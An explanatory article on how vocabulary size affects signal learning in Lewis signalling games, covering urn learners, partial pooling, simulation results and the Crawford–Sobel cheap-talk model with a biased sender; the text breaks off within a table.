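# How vocabulary size affects whether learning agents develop useful signals

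## What a vocabulary is and what its size limits

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how agents with no common language come to share one. The agents are computer programs that learn by trial and error. Each gets a set of initially meaningless symbols, perhaps only the numbers 1 to 10. If the agents do well at a joint task only when one of them knows what another has seen, they may begin to use the symbols consistently and so develop their own code. Some researchers use these experiments to study how human language could have begun. Others want to build teams of machines that coordinate better or that people can talk to. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications in the field.

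The basic model predates the machine learning research on learned signals. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which signals acquire meaning by convention alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later asked how simple the players could be and still develop meaningful signals.

The vocabulary size, V, is the number of symbols the experimenter gives the agents, and it can be as small as two. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) gave their agents 100 symbols in the main experiments and listed the need to fix this number in advance as a limitation of their method. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zaiem and Bennequin (2019) judged the influence of vocabulary size on performance to be huge.

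### A code from reward alone

The game has two players, a sender and a receiver. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) divides each round into four steps. First, the world is in one of N states, and the sender sees which. The sender then sends one of V symbols. The receiver sees the symbol but not the state, and chooses an act. Finally, both players receive a payoff, which in the simplest version is 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it doesn't. Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk because the symbols commit neither player to anything and affect the payoff only through the receiver's act.

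A simple example has four states, four symbols and four acts. The states are rain, sun, snow and fog, each equally likely. The symbols are A, B, C and D. The receiver's acts are fetching an umbrella, a hat, boots or a lamp, and each suits a different kind of weather.

The players can learn using only urns and balls. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with four balls, one for each symbol. The receiver has one urn for each symbol, and each starts with four balls, one for each act. To choose a symbol or act, a player draws a ball at random from the urn for the state or symbol it has just seen, then puts it back. If the players succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from; otherwise, the urns stay the same.

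At first the pair succeeds by luck one time in four. Suppose it rains, the sender draws C, and the receiver draws the umbrella. Now two of the five balls in the sender's rain urn are C, and two of the five in the receiver's C urn are umbrellas. The next time it rains, the chance of success is 2/5 × 2/5 for symbol C, plus 1/5 × 1/4 for each of the other three symbols, which totals 0.31, up from 0.25.

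The same lucky round has made C slightly worse for every other state. If it snows and the sender draws C, the receiver now picks the boots with probability 1/5 instead of 1/4. The sender therefore tends to earn more rewards in snow by drawing A, B or D, and the snow urn tends to fill with those symbols. As C becomes more closely tied to rain and less to the other states, these small biases can grow over thousands of rounds into a signalling system, a code in which every state has its own symbol and the receiver reads each one correctly.

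This game has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codes, all equally good, and chance early in learning determines which one a pair of players adopts. Players from two pairs that learn separately will therefore probably fail to understand each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same point about learned codes in general.

The pair can also get stuck. Suppose the sender sends A for both rain and sun, either B or C for snow, and D for fog. The receiver answers A sometimes with the umbrella and sometimes with the hat, and reads the other symbols correctly. The players succeed in three rounds out of four. Neither can do better alone. If the sender tries C for rain, the receiver fetches the boots, and if the receiver tries answering C with the umbrella, it fails because C only arrives in snow. This is partial pooling, a stable code in which some states share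 a symbol although a better code exists. B and C are synonyms, two symbols for one state, and the pair needs one of them to tell rain from sun. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) showed that such codes can evolve once there are more than two states, and found that about 22% of simulated runs of the four-by-four game failed to reach a perfect code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved that urn learners end in codes of this kind with positive probability.

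Babbling, in which the sender's symbols are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them, is even worse. Garrido-Merchán points out that babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

### Two ceilings

However well the players learn, V limits them in two ways.

One limit is on how much information a symbol can carry, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) writes as H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), with logarithms to base 2. It is greatest when all values are equally likely, and for V symbols that maximum is log2 V bits. A symbol can't remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, so it carries at most one bit in a vocabulary of two symbols,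 two bits in a vocabulary of four, and about 6.6 bits in a vocabulary of a hundred.

The other limit concerns success. If the N states are equally likely and the receiver must guess which one occurred, the best possible success rate is min(N, V)/N. The reason is that the receiver has only V different things to react to. Write σ(m|s) for the probability that the sender sends symbol m in state s, and ρ(s|m) for the probability that the receiver answers m with the act that fits s. Then

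success rate = (1/N) × Σ σ(m|s) ρ(s|m), summed over all states and symbols.

No σ is larger than 1, so replacing every σ by 1 can only raise the sum. What remains is the sum of the receiver's probabilities, which add up to 1 for each symbol and therefore to V at most over all of them. So the success rate is at most V/N, and of course it is never above 1. Hu and colleagues derive the same bound by another route. For eight states it works out like this:

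| Vocabulary size V | Most bits per symbol (log2 V) | Best success rate, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 100% |
| 16 | 4 | 100% |

With eight equally likely states, a receiver that gets no signal guesses correctly 12.5% of the time, and two symbols can double that to 25%. Going from eight symbols to sixteen doesn't raise the maximum success rate, because sixteen symbols could carry four bits but the states contain only three.

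A code can reach the limit on accuracy without reaching the limit on information. With four symbols and eight equally likely states, the sender could use each symbol for two states, or use three symbols for one state each and the fourth for the remaining five. Either code lets the receiver be right half the time, but the first carries 2 bits and the second about 1.55.

The formula also assumes that the states are equally likely. If they aren't, the best success rate is the combined probability of the V most common states. For example, if one of eight states occurs half the time and the other seven are equally likely, the receiver can be right 50% of the time with no message, and a second symbol raises the best success rate only to about 57%.

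N should be the number of things the receiver must tell apart, which can be much smaller than the number of things in the world. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) discusses a game with pictures of about 500 kinds of object, in which the receiver only has to choose between two pictures that the sender also sees. Two symbols could be enough if the agents compare the pictures by something crude, such as average pixel intensity.

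### The price of a larger vocabulary

Spare symbols can't lower a ceiling, so a designer who considered only the ceilings might provide as many symbols as possible. Spare symbols might also help with learning, since a state stuck sharing a symbol could switch to an unused one.

But the agents have to learn what every symbol is for. The urn players adjust one number for each pair of state and symbol and another for each pair of symbol and act. That makes 2NV numbers in total, or 128 for eight states and eight symbols and 256 if V doubles. The chance of an accidental success at the very start is 1/N whatever V is, so a larger vocabulary doesn't make early rewards rarer, but it spreads them over more symbols. With sixteen symbols, the receiver at first sees any particular symbol in one round out of sixteen, and two senders who haven't learned anything pick the same symbol for the same state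 one time in sixteen.

Toquebiau and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the vocabulary size V, which sets the size of the space the speaker has to search. A small vocabulary may push agents towards a shared convention by forcing them to reuse the same few symbols, but one that is too small prevents them from making the distinctions the task requires.

The same tension can be stated mathematically. Rita, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that, under mild assumptions, the quantity agents minimise when they learn a Lewis game splits into two parts. One part falls as the messages become more informative about the states, and the other falls as sender and receiver come to interpret the messages alike. A larger V gives more room to reduce the first part but plausibly makes the second harder to reduce. The net effect depends on the game, the learning rule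 and the number of agents.

### Symbols, strings and the symbols agents really use

Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, define a message as a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and many experiments use messages of this form. The vocabulary size V is the number of symbols available at each position, and the message length L is the number of positions. The message space, the set of all messages an agent can send, contains V messages when the agent sends one symbol and V to the power L when it sends strings of length L.

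When agents send strings of symbols, the number of possible strings replaces V in both ceilings. Two symbols in strings of three make eight messages, enough to give each of eight states its own message. Ten symbols in strings of two make a hundred messages, as many as a hundred symbols sent one at a time. The learning problem is different, though, because agents using strings must also work out what a symbol contributes in each position.

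Peters and colleagues complain that many authors use "word" and "symbol" interchangeably. A "vocabulary of 100" can therefore mean different things in different papers. Peters and colleagues define the vocabulary as the set of words, where words are made up of characters and messages are made up of words.

The effective vocabulary is the set of symbols that trained agents actually use, and it is often far smaller than V. Peters and colleagues list a common measure, active words, which counts every word an agent uses. Toquebiau and colleagues count the smallest set of symbols that covers 95% of utterances, so rare accidental symbols don't inflate the figure. In one of their tasks, where each scene held only two objects, agents with 100 symbols available relied on about four. The same gap appears when messages are strings of symbols. Zaiem and Bennequin tabulate an experiment by Angeliki Lazaridou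 and colleagues in which the speaker had ten symbols and a maximum message length of two, and used 31 of at least 100 possible messages.

### Learning through a discrete symbol

The urns are an example of tabular reinforcement. The agent keeps a table with a number for every option in every situation, and increases the number when that option is rewarded. This works for a few states, but it fails for photographs because almost every photograph is new and would need its own urn.

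Most recent experiments instead use neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Normally a network learns by comparing its output with the right answer and passing the error backwards, layer by layer, to work out how each weight should change. Symbols interfere with this process. The sender sends either A or B, with nothing in between, so a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change what the receiver gets. As Lazaridou and Baroni explain, agents that communicate through discrete symbols cannot pass rich error information back through each other.

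Policy gradient methods avoid the problem by using only the reward. The sender's network assigns each symbol a probability, draws one, and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. In REINFORCE, the simplest such method, the weights then change to make the chosen symbol more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. This is similar to adding a ball to an urn. If the reward for failure is 0, the sender learns nothing from a failed round, and a successful round gives it evidence only about the symbol it sent.

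The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation lets the sender transmit a blend of symbols during training. The network gives each symbol a score, and the method adds random noise to every score. Choosing the highest noisy score would be the same as drawing a symbol at random with the network's own probabilities. Instead, a smooth formula turns the noisy scores into fractions that add up to 1, so the receiver might get 90% A, 8% B and 2% C. Training can pass errors back through this blend, so the sender learns from every round how each symbol would have changed the result. A setting called the temperature controls how close the blend is to a single symbol. The speaker in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022), a study of codes learned from images, produces its strings this way. A blend can carry more information than a symbol, so the ceilings strictly apply only when the agents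 send whole symbols.

### How researchers measure a code

The success rate is the share of rounds in which the receiver's act fits the state. It is the most direct measure when communication is the whole task.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which a message reduces uncertainty about the state, on average:

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) log2 [ P(s, m) / (P(s) P(m)) ], summed over states s and messages m.

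For the weather game, a perfect code scores 2 bits, the partial pooling code above scores 1.5, and babbling scores 0. Synonyms don't reduce the score, because the receiver can still recover the state from either one. But the formula doesn't include the receiver's behaviour, so a sender can score the full 2 bits even if the receiver ignores its signals.

Conventionality matters when there are more than two agents. It is the probability that two randomly chosen agents from a population use the same symbol for the same thing in the same scene. To compute it, Toquebiau and colleagues show one scene to all n agents, count the number u who choose each symbol, add up u(u − 1) over the symbols, and divide by n(n − 1). If seven agents out of ten say A and three say B, the result is (42 + 6)/90, or about 53%. Conventionality measures only agreement, so a population that says A in every situation has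 perfect conventionality even though it communicates nothing.

The terms positive signalling and positive listening come from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it sees or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with an empty message. To test for listening, the experimenter can swap the message, hold everything else fixed and see whether the probabilities of the receiver's acts shift. Lowe and colleagues found agents that showed positive signalling even though no agent showed positive listening.

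The welfare gain is the rise in the agents' payoffs over the same game played without informative messages. In the two-state, two-symbol game that Garrido-Merchán works through, guessing earns each player 0.5 on average and a perfect code earns 1, so the gain is 0.5. With eight equally likely states, the gain can't exceed 0.125 for two symbols, or 0.875 for eight or more. The gain is harder to measure when agents do more than communicate. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that a drop in performance after an experimenter removes the channel proves little by itself, because the channel's extra network capacity may have helped the agents learn without carrying any messages.

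## Two simple learners naming a few states

The urn learners follow a rule simple enough that mathematicians can prove where their learning ends up. Economists call the rule Roth–Erev learning, after Alvin Roth and Ido Erev.

### Three rounds by hand

One table describes both players. Write w(s, m) for the number of balls that tie state s to symbol m. Every entry starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever that pair brings a success. The two players always earn a reward together, so their counts for any pair match, and they simply read the table in different directions:

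sender's probability of sending m in state s = w(s, m) / (total of row s)

receiver's probability of answering m with the act for s = w(s, m) / (total of column m)

Without fog, the weather game has three states, but the pair keeps all four symbols and starts with a one-in-three chance of success. In round one it rains, the sender draws B and the receiver draws the umbrella, so the rain–B entry goes up to 2. In round two the sun shines and the sender draws B again. The receiver draws an umbrella from its B urn, which now holds two umbrellas, one hat and one pair of boots. The round fails and nothing changes. In round three the sun shines, the sender draws D and the receiver draws the hat, so the sun–D entry goes up to 2.

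| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Sun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Snow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

If it rains next, the pair succeeds with probability 2/5 × 2/4 through B, 1/5 × 1/3 through each of A and C, and 1/5 × 1/4 through D, for a total of 38%. The chance of success is the same for sun. For snow, it has dropped from 33% to 29%, because B is now more likely to be read as rain and D as sun. The average over the three states is 35.3%.

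### Where the learning ends

Hu and colleagues track progress with a single number, which they call the communication potential:

H = Σ w(s, m)² / (total of row s × total of column m), summed over all states and symbols.

The chance of success in the next round is H/N. In the example, H was 1 at the start and is 1.058 after three rounds. H can never exceed the smaller of N and V.

The first theorem is that, on average, the next round never lowers H. This is easy to check for the first round, which fails two times in three, leaving H at 1, and succeeds one time in three, raising H to 1.025. Later, a lucky success with an unusual symbol can lower H, but the average change is still never negative. Since H also has an upper limit, it must settle at some value with probability 1.

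The value depends on how the links between states and symbols compete. Hu and colleagues define the efficiency of a link as w(s, m) × (total of the whole table) / (row total × column total). On average, a link's share of all the balls grows if its efficiency is above H and shrinks if it is below. In the table above, H is 1.058, and the efficiencies are 1.4 for rain–B, 1.17 for snow–A and 0.88 for snow–B. So, without the players planning it, snow tends to shift away from B, which is becoming linked to rain, and towards A or C, which are still free.

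Learning settles where every surviving link is equally efficient. Many of these resting points are unstable, including babbling, where any small imbalance tends to grow. Hu and colleagues proved that at the stable ones, a state with more than one symbol cannot share any of them with another state. Suppose the sender uses A and B for rain, and also uses B for sun. This breaks the rule because rain has two symbols and shares one of them with sun. The receiver always brings the umbrella after A but only sometimes after B, so A earns balls faster in rain, and the sender gradually comes to use B only for sun.

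Learners reach every code that obeys the rule, good or bad, with positive probability.

### Counting clusters

If we draw the states in one column and the symbols in another, and join each state to the symbols the sender uses for it, the drawing splits into separate clusters. Under the rule, each cluster has either one state with one or more symbols, or one symbol with one or more states.

A cluster with one state always succeeds when that state occurs, however many synonyms it has. In a cluster with one symbol and k states, the receiver sees the same symbol every time, and its probabilities for the k fitting acts add up to 1. Summed over those k states, the success probabilities therefore come to 1 as well. So each cluster contributes exactly one state's worth of success, and

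long-run success rate = number of clusters / N.

The stuck four-state weather code has three clusters, hence its success rate of 3/4.

With three states and four symbols, the pair has one more symbol than it needs, but it can still end up with A, B and C all meaning rain and D meaning both sun and snow. This code has two clusters and a success rate of 2/3. Rain uses three symbols, so no spare is left to separate sun from snow. As in the four-state code, neither player can do better by changing alone.

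Barrett published the urn contents of one stuck run, with three states and three symbols, after a million rounds. State 1 had two symbols, and states 2 and 3 shared the third. When state 3 came up, the sender had one chance in 126,808 of trying the second of state 1's symbols, and the receiver had one chance in 146,831 of answering that symbol correctly. Both would happen together only about once in 19 billion occurrences of state 3.

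A larger vocabulary makes such endings rarer, and the number of possible codes of each kind may explain why. With three states, a stable code has either three clusters, which makes it perfect, or two. The table lists the number of each kind alongside the failure rates Barrett found in batches of 200 simulated runs.

| Symbols (3 states) | Perfect codes | Stuck codes | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
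| 3 | 6 | 9 | 12% |
| 4 | 36 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 150 | 15 | none |

The learners don't pick codes at random, so the counts aren't probabilities. But each added symbol multiplies the number of good codes and adds only three bad ones. The theorem also means that learners with five symbols must get stuck occasionally, even though none did in 200 runs.

### How often pairs get stuck

When Barrett's learners had exactly as many symbols as states, they did worse as the number of states grew. They failed to reach a perfect code in 9.6% of runs with three states, about 22% with four and 59.4% with eight, based on 1,000 runs of a million rounds for each game. Longer runs helped only a little. In the four-state game, the failure rate was 32% after 10,000 rounds, 23% after 100,000 and 19% after 100 million, though the last figure comes from only 100 runs.

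These rates make the failures look worse than they were. Stuck runs still succeeded about 2/3 of the time with three states and about 3/4 with four. For eight states, Barrett reports that 54.8% of runs ended with a success rate between 75% and 87.5%, 4.5% between 62.5% and 75%, and 0.1% lower still. These success rates include the early rounds, when the learners did worse, so a run's rate approaches its final value from below, and most of the failed runs were probably approaching 7/8. If so, the average success rate falls only from about 97% with three states to 95% with four and 92% with eight.

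Barrett never saw a run settle below 50% and conjectured that none would if there are at least as many symbols as states. A later theorem by Hu and colleagues contradicts this. With five states and five symbols, four of the symbols could stand for one state and the fifth for the other four states. That code has two clusters, succeeds 40% of the time and satisfies the rule, so learners reach it with positive probability, though that probability must be very small.

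The theorem assumes that all states are equally likely, and urn learners do much worse when they aren't. Barrett ran the game with three states and three symbols, making one state more common each time. When the probabilities were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, 69 runs out of 100 reached a perfect code. When they were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, only 12 did. At 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 none did, and 37 runs settled at a success rate of 80%, which the receiver could have achieved without messages by always assuming the common state. Each symbol usually arrives in the common state, so all the receiver's urns fill up with the same act.

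People have trouble under the same conditions as simple learners. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) had small groups play signalling games. The groups quickly agreed on meanings in the simplest game, but agreed less often when there were more than two states or when some states were likelier than others.

### Spare symbols: better odds, slower start

There is a neat way to see what spare symbols buy. Suppose the sender assigns a symbol to each state completely at random, and the receiver then learns to respond to that code perfectly. The receiver gets one state right for every symbol in use, so the expected success rate is the expected number of different symbols divided by N. A particular symbol stays unused with probability (1 − 1/V)^N. The expected success rate is therefore

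V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^N] / N.

For four states it works out as follows.

| Symbols V | Expected success of a random code | Chance that all four states get different symbols | Entries in the receiver's table | Gain in success rate from the first lucky round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 9% | 16 | 0.56 points |
| 8 | 83% | 41% | 32 | 0.36 points |
| 16 | 91% | 67% | 64 | 0.21 points |

With sixteen symbols, the sender hardly needs to learn anything. Even a careless assignment usually gives a good code, because two states rarely get the same symbol by accident.

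The last two columns show the drawback of a larger vocabulary. Urn learners start out spreading each state over the whole vocabulary, so the receiver has to fill in all 64 entries at once. If the sender instead fixed its code at the start, the receiver would only have to learn the symbols it saw, at most four. The final column, calculated from the urn rule, gives the rise in the pair's overall chance of success, from 25%, after one successful round. The pair learns less from each success when it has more symbols.

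So the best vocabulary for learning quickly should be somewhat larger than N but not huge, and simulations support this. In *How signaling conventions are established*, Cochran and Barrett (2021) simulated groups of six senders and six receivers, all urn learners, who met at random and had two states and 2, 3, 4, 8 or 20 symbols. Averaged over 10,000 runs each, the groups with four symbols learned fastest in the short and medium run. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) reports a smaller effect for a single sender and receiver. With two states, they learned about as quickly with three symbols as with two, and the third symbol often survived as a synonym.

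The extra symbols also let a code drift. If a state has two synonyms, the sender can switch between them without doing worse, and nothing pushes it back. Hu and colleagues cite a theorem that a code is evolutionarily stable, meaning that any deviation from it does worse, only if N and V are equal and the code is one-to-one. This drift is harmless for two players who remember everything.

Extra symbols are less harmless for people. Cochran and Barrett also ran the game in the laboratory, with groups of twelve students playing for 60 rounds. With two states, seven of eight sessions came close to a shared code when there were two symbols, six of eight with three symbols, and five of eight with six. Eight sessions per condition are too few to conclude much from that decline. The difference in speed is stronger evidence, as groups with more symbols also took longer to come close to a shared code,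 whereas simulated urn learners do better with three symbols than with two.

Memory is probably the cause. Each sender usually settled on one symbol per state, but the choices differed between senders, so the receivers had to learn all of them. In every successful session with six symbols, three symbols ended up meaning one state, two meant the other, and one dropped out of use. The receivers sometimes read a rare symbol correctly and then got it wrong several rounds later. Urn learners don't forget in this way because balls are never removed from the urn.

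People also learned differently from the urn model. In the game with two states and two symbols, about 90% of players repeated the first choice that had worked for them, compared with the 67% the urn rule predicts. Cochran and Barrett describe this as "win-stay/lose-shift with inertia", in which players keep doing what works and switch only after several failures in a row. Players who learn this way can agree on a code about a hundred times faster than urn learners.

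### Too few symbols

With fewer symbols than states, the highest possible success rate is lower, and urn learners almost always reach it. The next table covers four states, with failure rates from Barrett's 200 runs per row. The average success rates are calculated from the cluster formula, assuming that stuck runs with four or more symbols ended one cluster short of the maximum.

| Symbols (4 states) | Ceiling | Runs that missed the ceiling | Average long-run success |
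|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | none | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 18.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 3% | 99% |
| 6 | 100% | 1.5% | above 99% |

Learners therefore get stuck mostly when they have just enough symbols to name every state. With two symbols they can't get stuck, because the only stable codes have two clusters. With three symbols they can get stuck in a two-cluster code, and the single failed run in Barrett's batch ended at 50% success. Still, every added symbol improved long-run success, and the biggest gains came before the vocabulary reached the number of states.

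The cluster rule also explains a puzzle in Skyrms's simulations of three states with two symbols. The sender and receiver can reach the maximum success rate of 2/3 in two ways. In the first, the sender gives one state its own symbol and uses the other symbol for the remaining two states. In the second, the receiver commits to one act per symbol, and the sender switches between both symbols in the state that neither act fits. Skyrms saw only the first. In the second, the state with two symbols shares each of them with another state, which breaks the rule and makes the code unstable.

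Human players did far worse at this game than urn learners do. Only three of Cochran and Barrett's twelve sessions came near the ceiling, and giving four of the groups 90 rounds instead of 60 made no difference. In simulations of the same set-up, 99% of urn-learning groups reached a success rate of at least 65%. A plausible explanation is that the human players used win-stay/lose-shift. A third of all rounds must fail whatever the players do, so a player who switches after a few failures keeps abandoning good habits. Urn learners avoid this problem because they ignore failures.

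In all these games, a near miss counts as a total failure. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, instead study a game with infinitely many states (such as all the shades of a colour), only V words, and a loss that grows with the distance between the true state and the receiver's interpretation. They proved that the best code divides the states into V convex regions, each with a prototype. The sender picks the word whose prototype is closest to the true state, so the regions form a Voronoi tessellation. The receiver answers with the best single guess for that word's region, which is the region's average if the loss is the squared distance.

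In the simplest example, states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two words, "left" and "right", divide them at a border K. The prototypes are the midpoints of the two regions, K/2 and (1 + K)/2. The border must lie halfway between the prototypes, so K = 1/2 and the prototypes are 1/4 and 3/4. The average squared error is then 1/48, compared with 1/12 for a single word. With V words, the same reasoning gives an error of 1/(12V²), so doubling the vocabulary cuts the error to a quarter.

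Jäger and colleagues showed that an efficient code in this game uses every word, because the sender could always use an idle one to split a region in two. But the gains shrink quickly, since going from one word to two reduces squared error by 0.0625, while going from four to eight reduces it by only about 0.004.

Learners can still end up with a poor code. Jäger and colleagues studied states spread over a rectangle with unequal sides, in a population where more successful strategies gradually become more common. With two words, splitting the rectangle into top and bottom or into left and right is stable, but only one of these splits is the best. In their numerical examples where some states are more common than others, the common states get small, precise regions and the rare ones share large regions. A later extension, *Effects of noise on the grammar of language*, adds the risk that the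 receiver mistakes one word for a similar one. The best sender may then use words for average states less often and words for extremes more often.

### Inventing symbols as needed

If too few symbols cap success and too many slow learning, the players might do better to start with a few symbols and add more themselves. *Inventing new signals* (Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell, 2012) extends the urn model in this way. It borrows from the Hoppe–Pólya urn, which contains one special ball. Whoever draws that ball puts it back and adds a ball of a new colour, which in a signalling game is a new symbol. Without the special ball, the model is ordinary urn learning.

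Alexander and colleagues found that invention helps the players avoid partial pooling, and Barrett's stuck run shows how much difference a new symbol could make. If the sender's urn for state 3 held one special ball that introduced a new symbol, the sender would draw it about once in 127,000 occurrences of that state. The receiver would have learned no response to the symbol, so it would guess correctly one time in three. The players would therefore succeed with the new symbol about once in 380,000 occurrences, whereas the old escape route needed 19 billion. The new symbol would also tend to spread, because after one success the receiver would respond to it correctly half the time (two balls out of four), while the shared symbol led to the right act for state 3 only 38% of the time.

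The vocabulary also grows slowly. In the plain Hoppe–Pólya urn, the special ball is drawn less often as the number of balls increases, so new colours become rarer. A thousand draws produce about 7 colours on average, and a million produce about 14.

Inventing symbols is harder to get right when the number of states also keeps growing. In an earlier model by Alexander, the players discovered new states at a constant rate and had difficulty learning to communicate. *Signaling in an Unknown World* describes a model in which new states appear ever more slowly and the players both invent symbols and forget old ones. They learn to communicate quickly if they balance the rates of invention and forgetting.

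### Escaping without more symbols

Changing how the agents learn can also affect the results when V is fixed. Barrett punished failure by removing balls from the urns that had produced it, always leaving at least one ball of each kind. In the game with four states and four symbols, adding one ball for a success and removing one for a failure raised the share of good runs from 78% to 99%. Removing two balls per failure lowered it to 76%. The best amount of punishment depends on the size of the game. With eight states and eight symbols, the one-for-one rule did badly, and almost a fifth of the runs ended with success rates below 50%. Adding two balls and removing one worked much better, with 89% of the runs in the top band, compared with 41% without punishment. Beginners in the larger game fail seven times out of eight, so harsh punishment removes the few good habits before they are established.

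Imperfect memory worked even better. After each round, Barrett multiplied the weight of every kind of ball by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which gradually distorts what the agents have learned. For three, four and eight states alike, the agents developed a perfect or nearly perfect code in all 100 runs.

Both remedies act on the learners' memories, whereas *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021) changes how the sender chooses its symbol. Its agents use Q-learning, in which each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each choice in each situation. After every round, the agent moves the estimate for the choice it made a little towards the reward it got.

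Their games are harder than naming states because a wrong act can earn partial credit. In one game, the receiver in state 2 often settled for an act that earned nearly as much as the best one and was safer if the message was misleading. The sender then had little reason to distinguish state 2 from state 3, and in many runs it used the same message for both. That shared message in turn gave the receiver a reason to keep choosing the safer act.

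Bhatt and Buro have the sender ask, for each message it could send, how likely a receiver would be to infer the true state from that message. By Bayes' rule, this is

p(s | m) = p(m | s) p(s) / Σ p(m | s′) p(s′), summed over all states s′,

where p(m | s) is the sender's own habit. The sender then transmits the message with the highest value, and a message that no state uses counts as 1. Suppose that the sender's habit is A for rain and D for both sun and snow. In snow, D would identify the weather with probability 1/2 and A with probability 0, while the unused B scores 1, so the sender switches to B.

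This trick relies on having enough messages. The sender has one favourite message per state, so if two of the N states share a favourite, there are at most N − 1 different favourites. Some message must therefore be free if V is at least N, but there may be no free message if V is smaller.

With this change, Bhatt and Buro's learners gave every state its own message and reached the best policy in nearly all runs, both in the hard game above and in 1,000 randomly generated games with three states and 1,000 with 32. They also tried an approximate version in Treasure Hunt, a grid world where one agent can easily see which tunnel holds the treasure and the other can reach it. Agents can earn at most 13 there without communicating. Ordinary learners exceeded 13 in 5 of 12 runs, and learners with the new sender did so in 11. In Bhatt and Buro's own tests, an existing method that directly rewards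 the sender for informative messages did slightly better, exceeding 13 in all 12 runs and earning an average reward of 16.45, compared with 14.29 for the new sender.

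## An adviser with a bias: learners given 3, 6 or 9 messages

In the games so far, the sender and the receiver earned the same reward, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. Many real senders do. Suppose a fundraiser knows exactly how much money a project needs, between nothing and 1 million, and a foundation must decide how much to give. The foundation wants to give what the project needs, while the fundraiser always wants the project to get 100,000 more than that. Both want a project that needs more money to get more, but the fundraiser always has a reason to exaggerate.

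*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard economic model of this situation, usually called the Crawford–Sobel game. In its most common version, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message, which has no direct effect on either player's loss. The receiver then picks an action a. The receiver loses (a − θ)² and the sender loses (a − θ − b)², where b is the bias, so the receiver's ideal action is θ and the sender's is θ + b. If 1 stands for 1 million, the fundraiser's bias is 0.1.

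### Why only a few messages survive

If the foundation believed every figure it heard, the fundraiser would add 100,000 to each. Once the foundation learned to subtract 100,000, the fundraiser would add 200,000. Each new correction would lead to a larger exaggeration, so no code made of exact figures can last.

A vague code can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the fundraiser says only "small" or "large", and "small" means a need below 300,000. The foundation's best response is to grant the average need in each range, which is 150,000 for "small" and 650,000 for "large". A fundraiser whose project needs exactly 300,000 would like 400,000, which is halfway between the two grants, and so doesn't care which word to use. With a smaller need the fundraiser prefers the smaller grant, and with a larger need the larger one. A fundraiser with a small need has no reason to exaggerate, because saying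 "large" would bring a grant too far above the amount they want.

Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium of the game works like this. The sender in effect reports which of several intervals the state lies in, and nothing more. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides, why the number of intervals is limited. With squared losses, the argument starts from two neighbouring actions and the border state at which the sender is indifferent between them. In that state, the sender's ideal action, the border plus b, must lie halfway between the two. The receiver takes the lower action only for states below the border, so that action is at least b below the sender's ideal. The higher action must then be at least b above it. Any two actions are therefore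 at least 2b apart, and only a limited number can fit between 0 and 1.

The exact limit comes from the same condition. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval. Write θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the borders. At border i, the sender's ideal lies halfway between the midpoints on either side:

θᵢ + b = ½ × [ (θᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/2 + (θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

which rearranges to

θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

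So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length x, then n intervals have a total length of nx + 2n(n − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, n intervals fit only if

2n(n − 1)b < 1.

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the same limit with the bias on the receiver's side instead.

With b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the maximum is two. With b = 0.05, it is 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three. With b = 0.01, it is 0.84 for seven and 1.12 for eight, so the maximum is seven. When b is 0.25 or more, two intervals no longer fit, and the only equilibrium is babbling.

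| Bias b | Most intervals | Their lengths | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.0159 |
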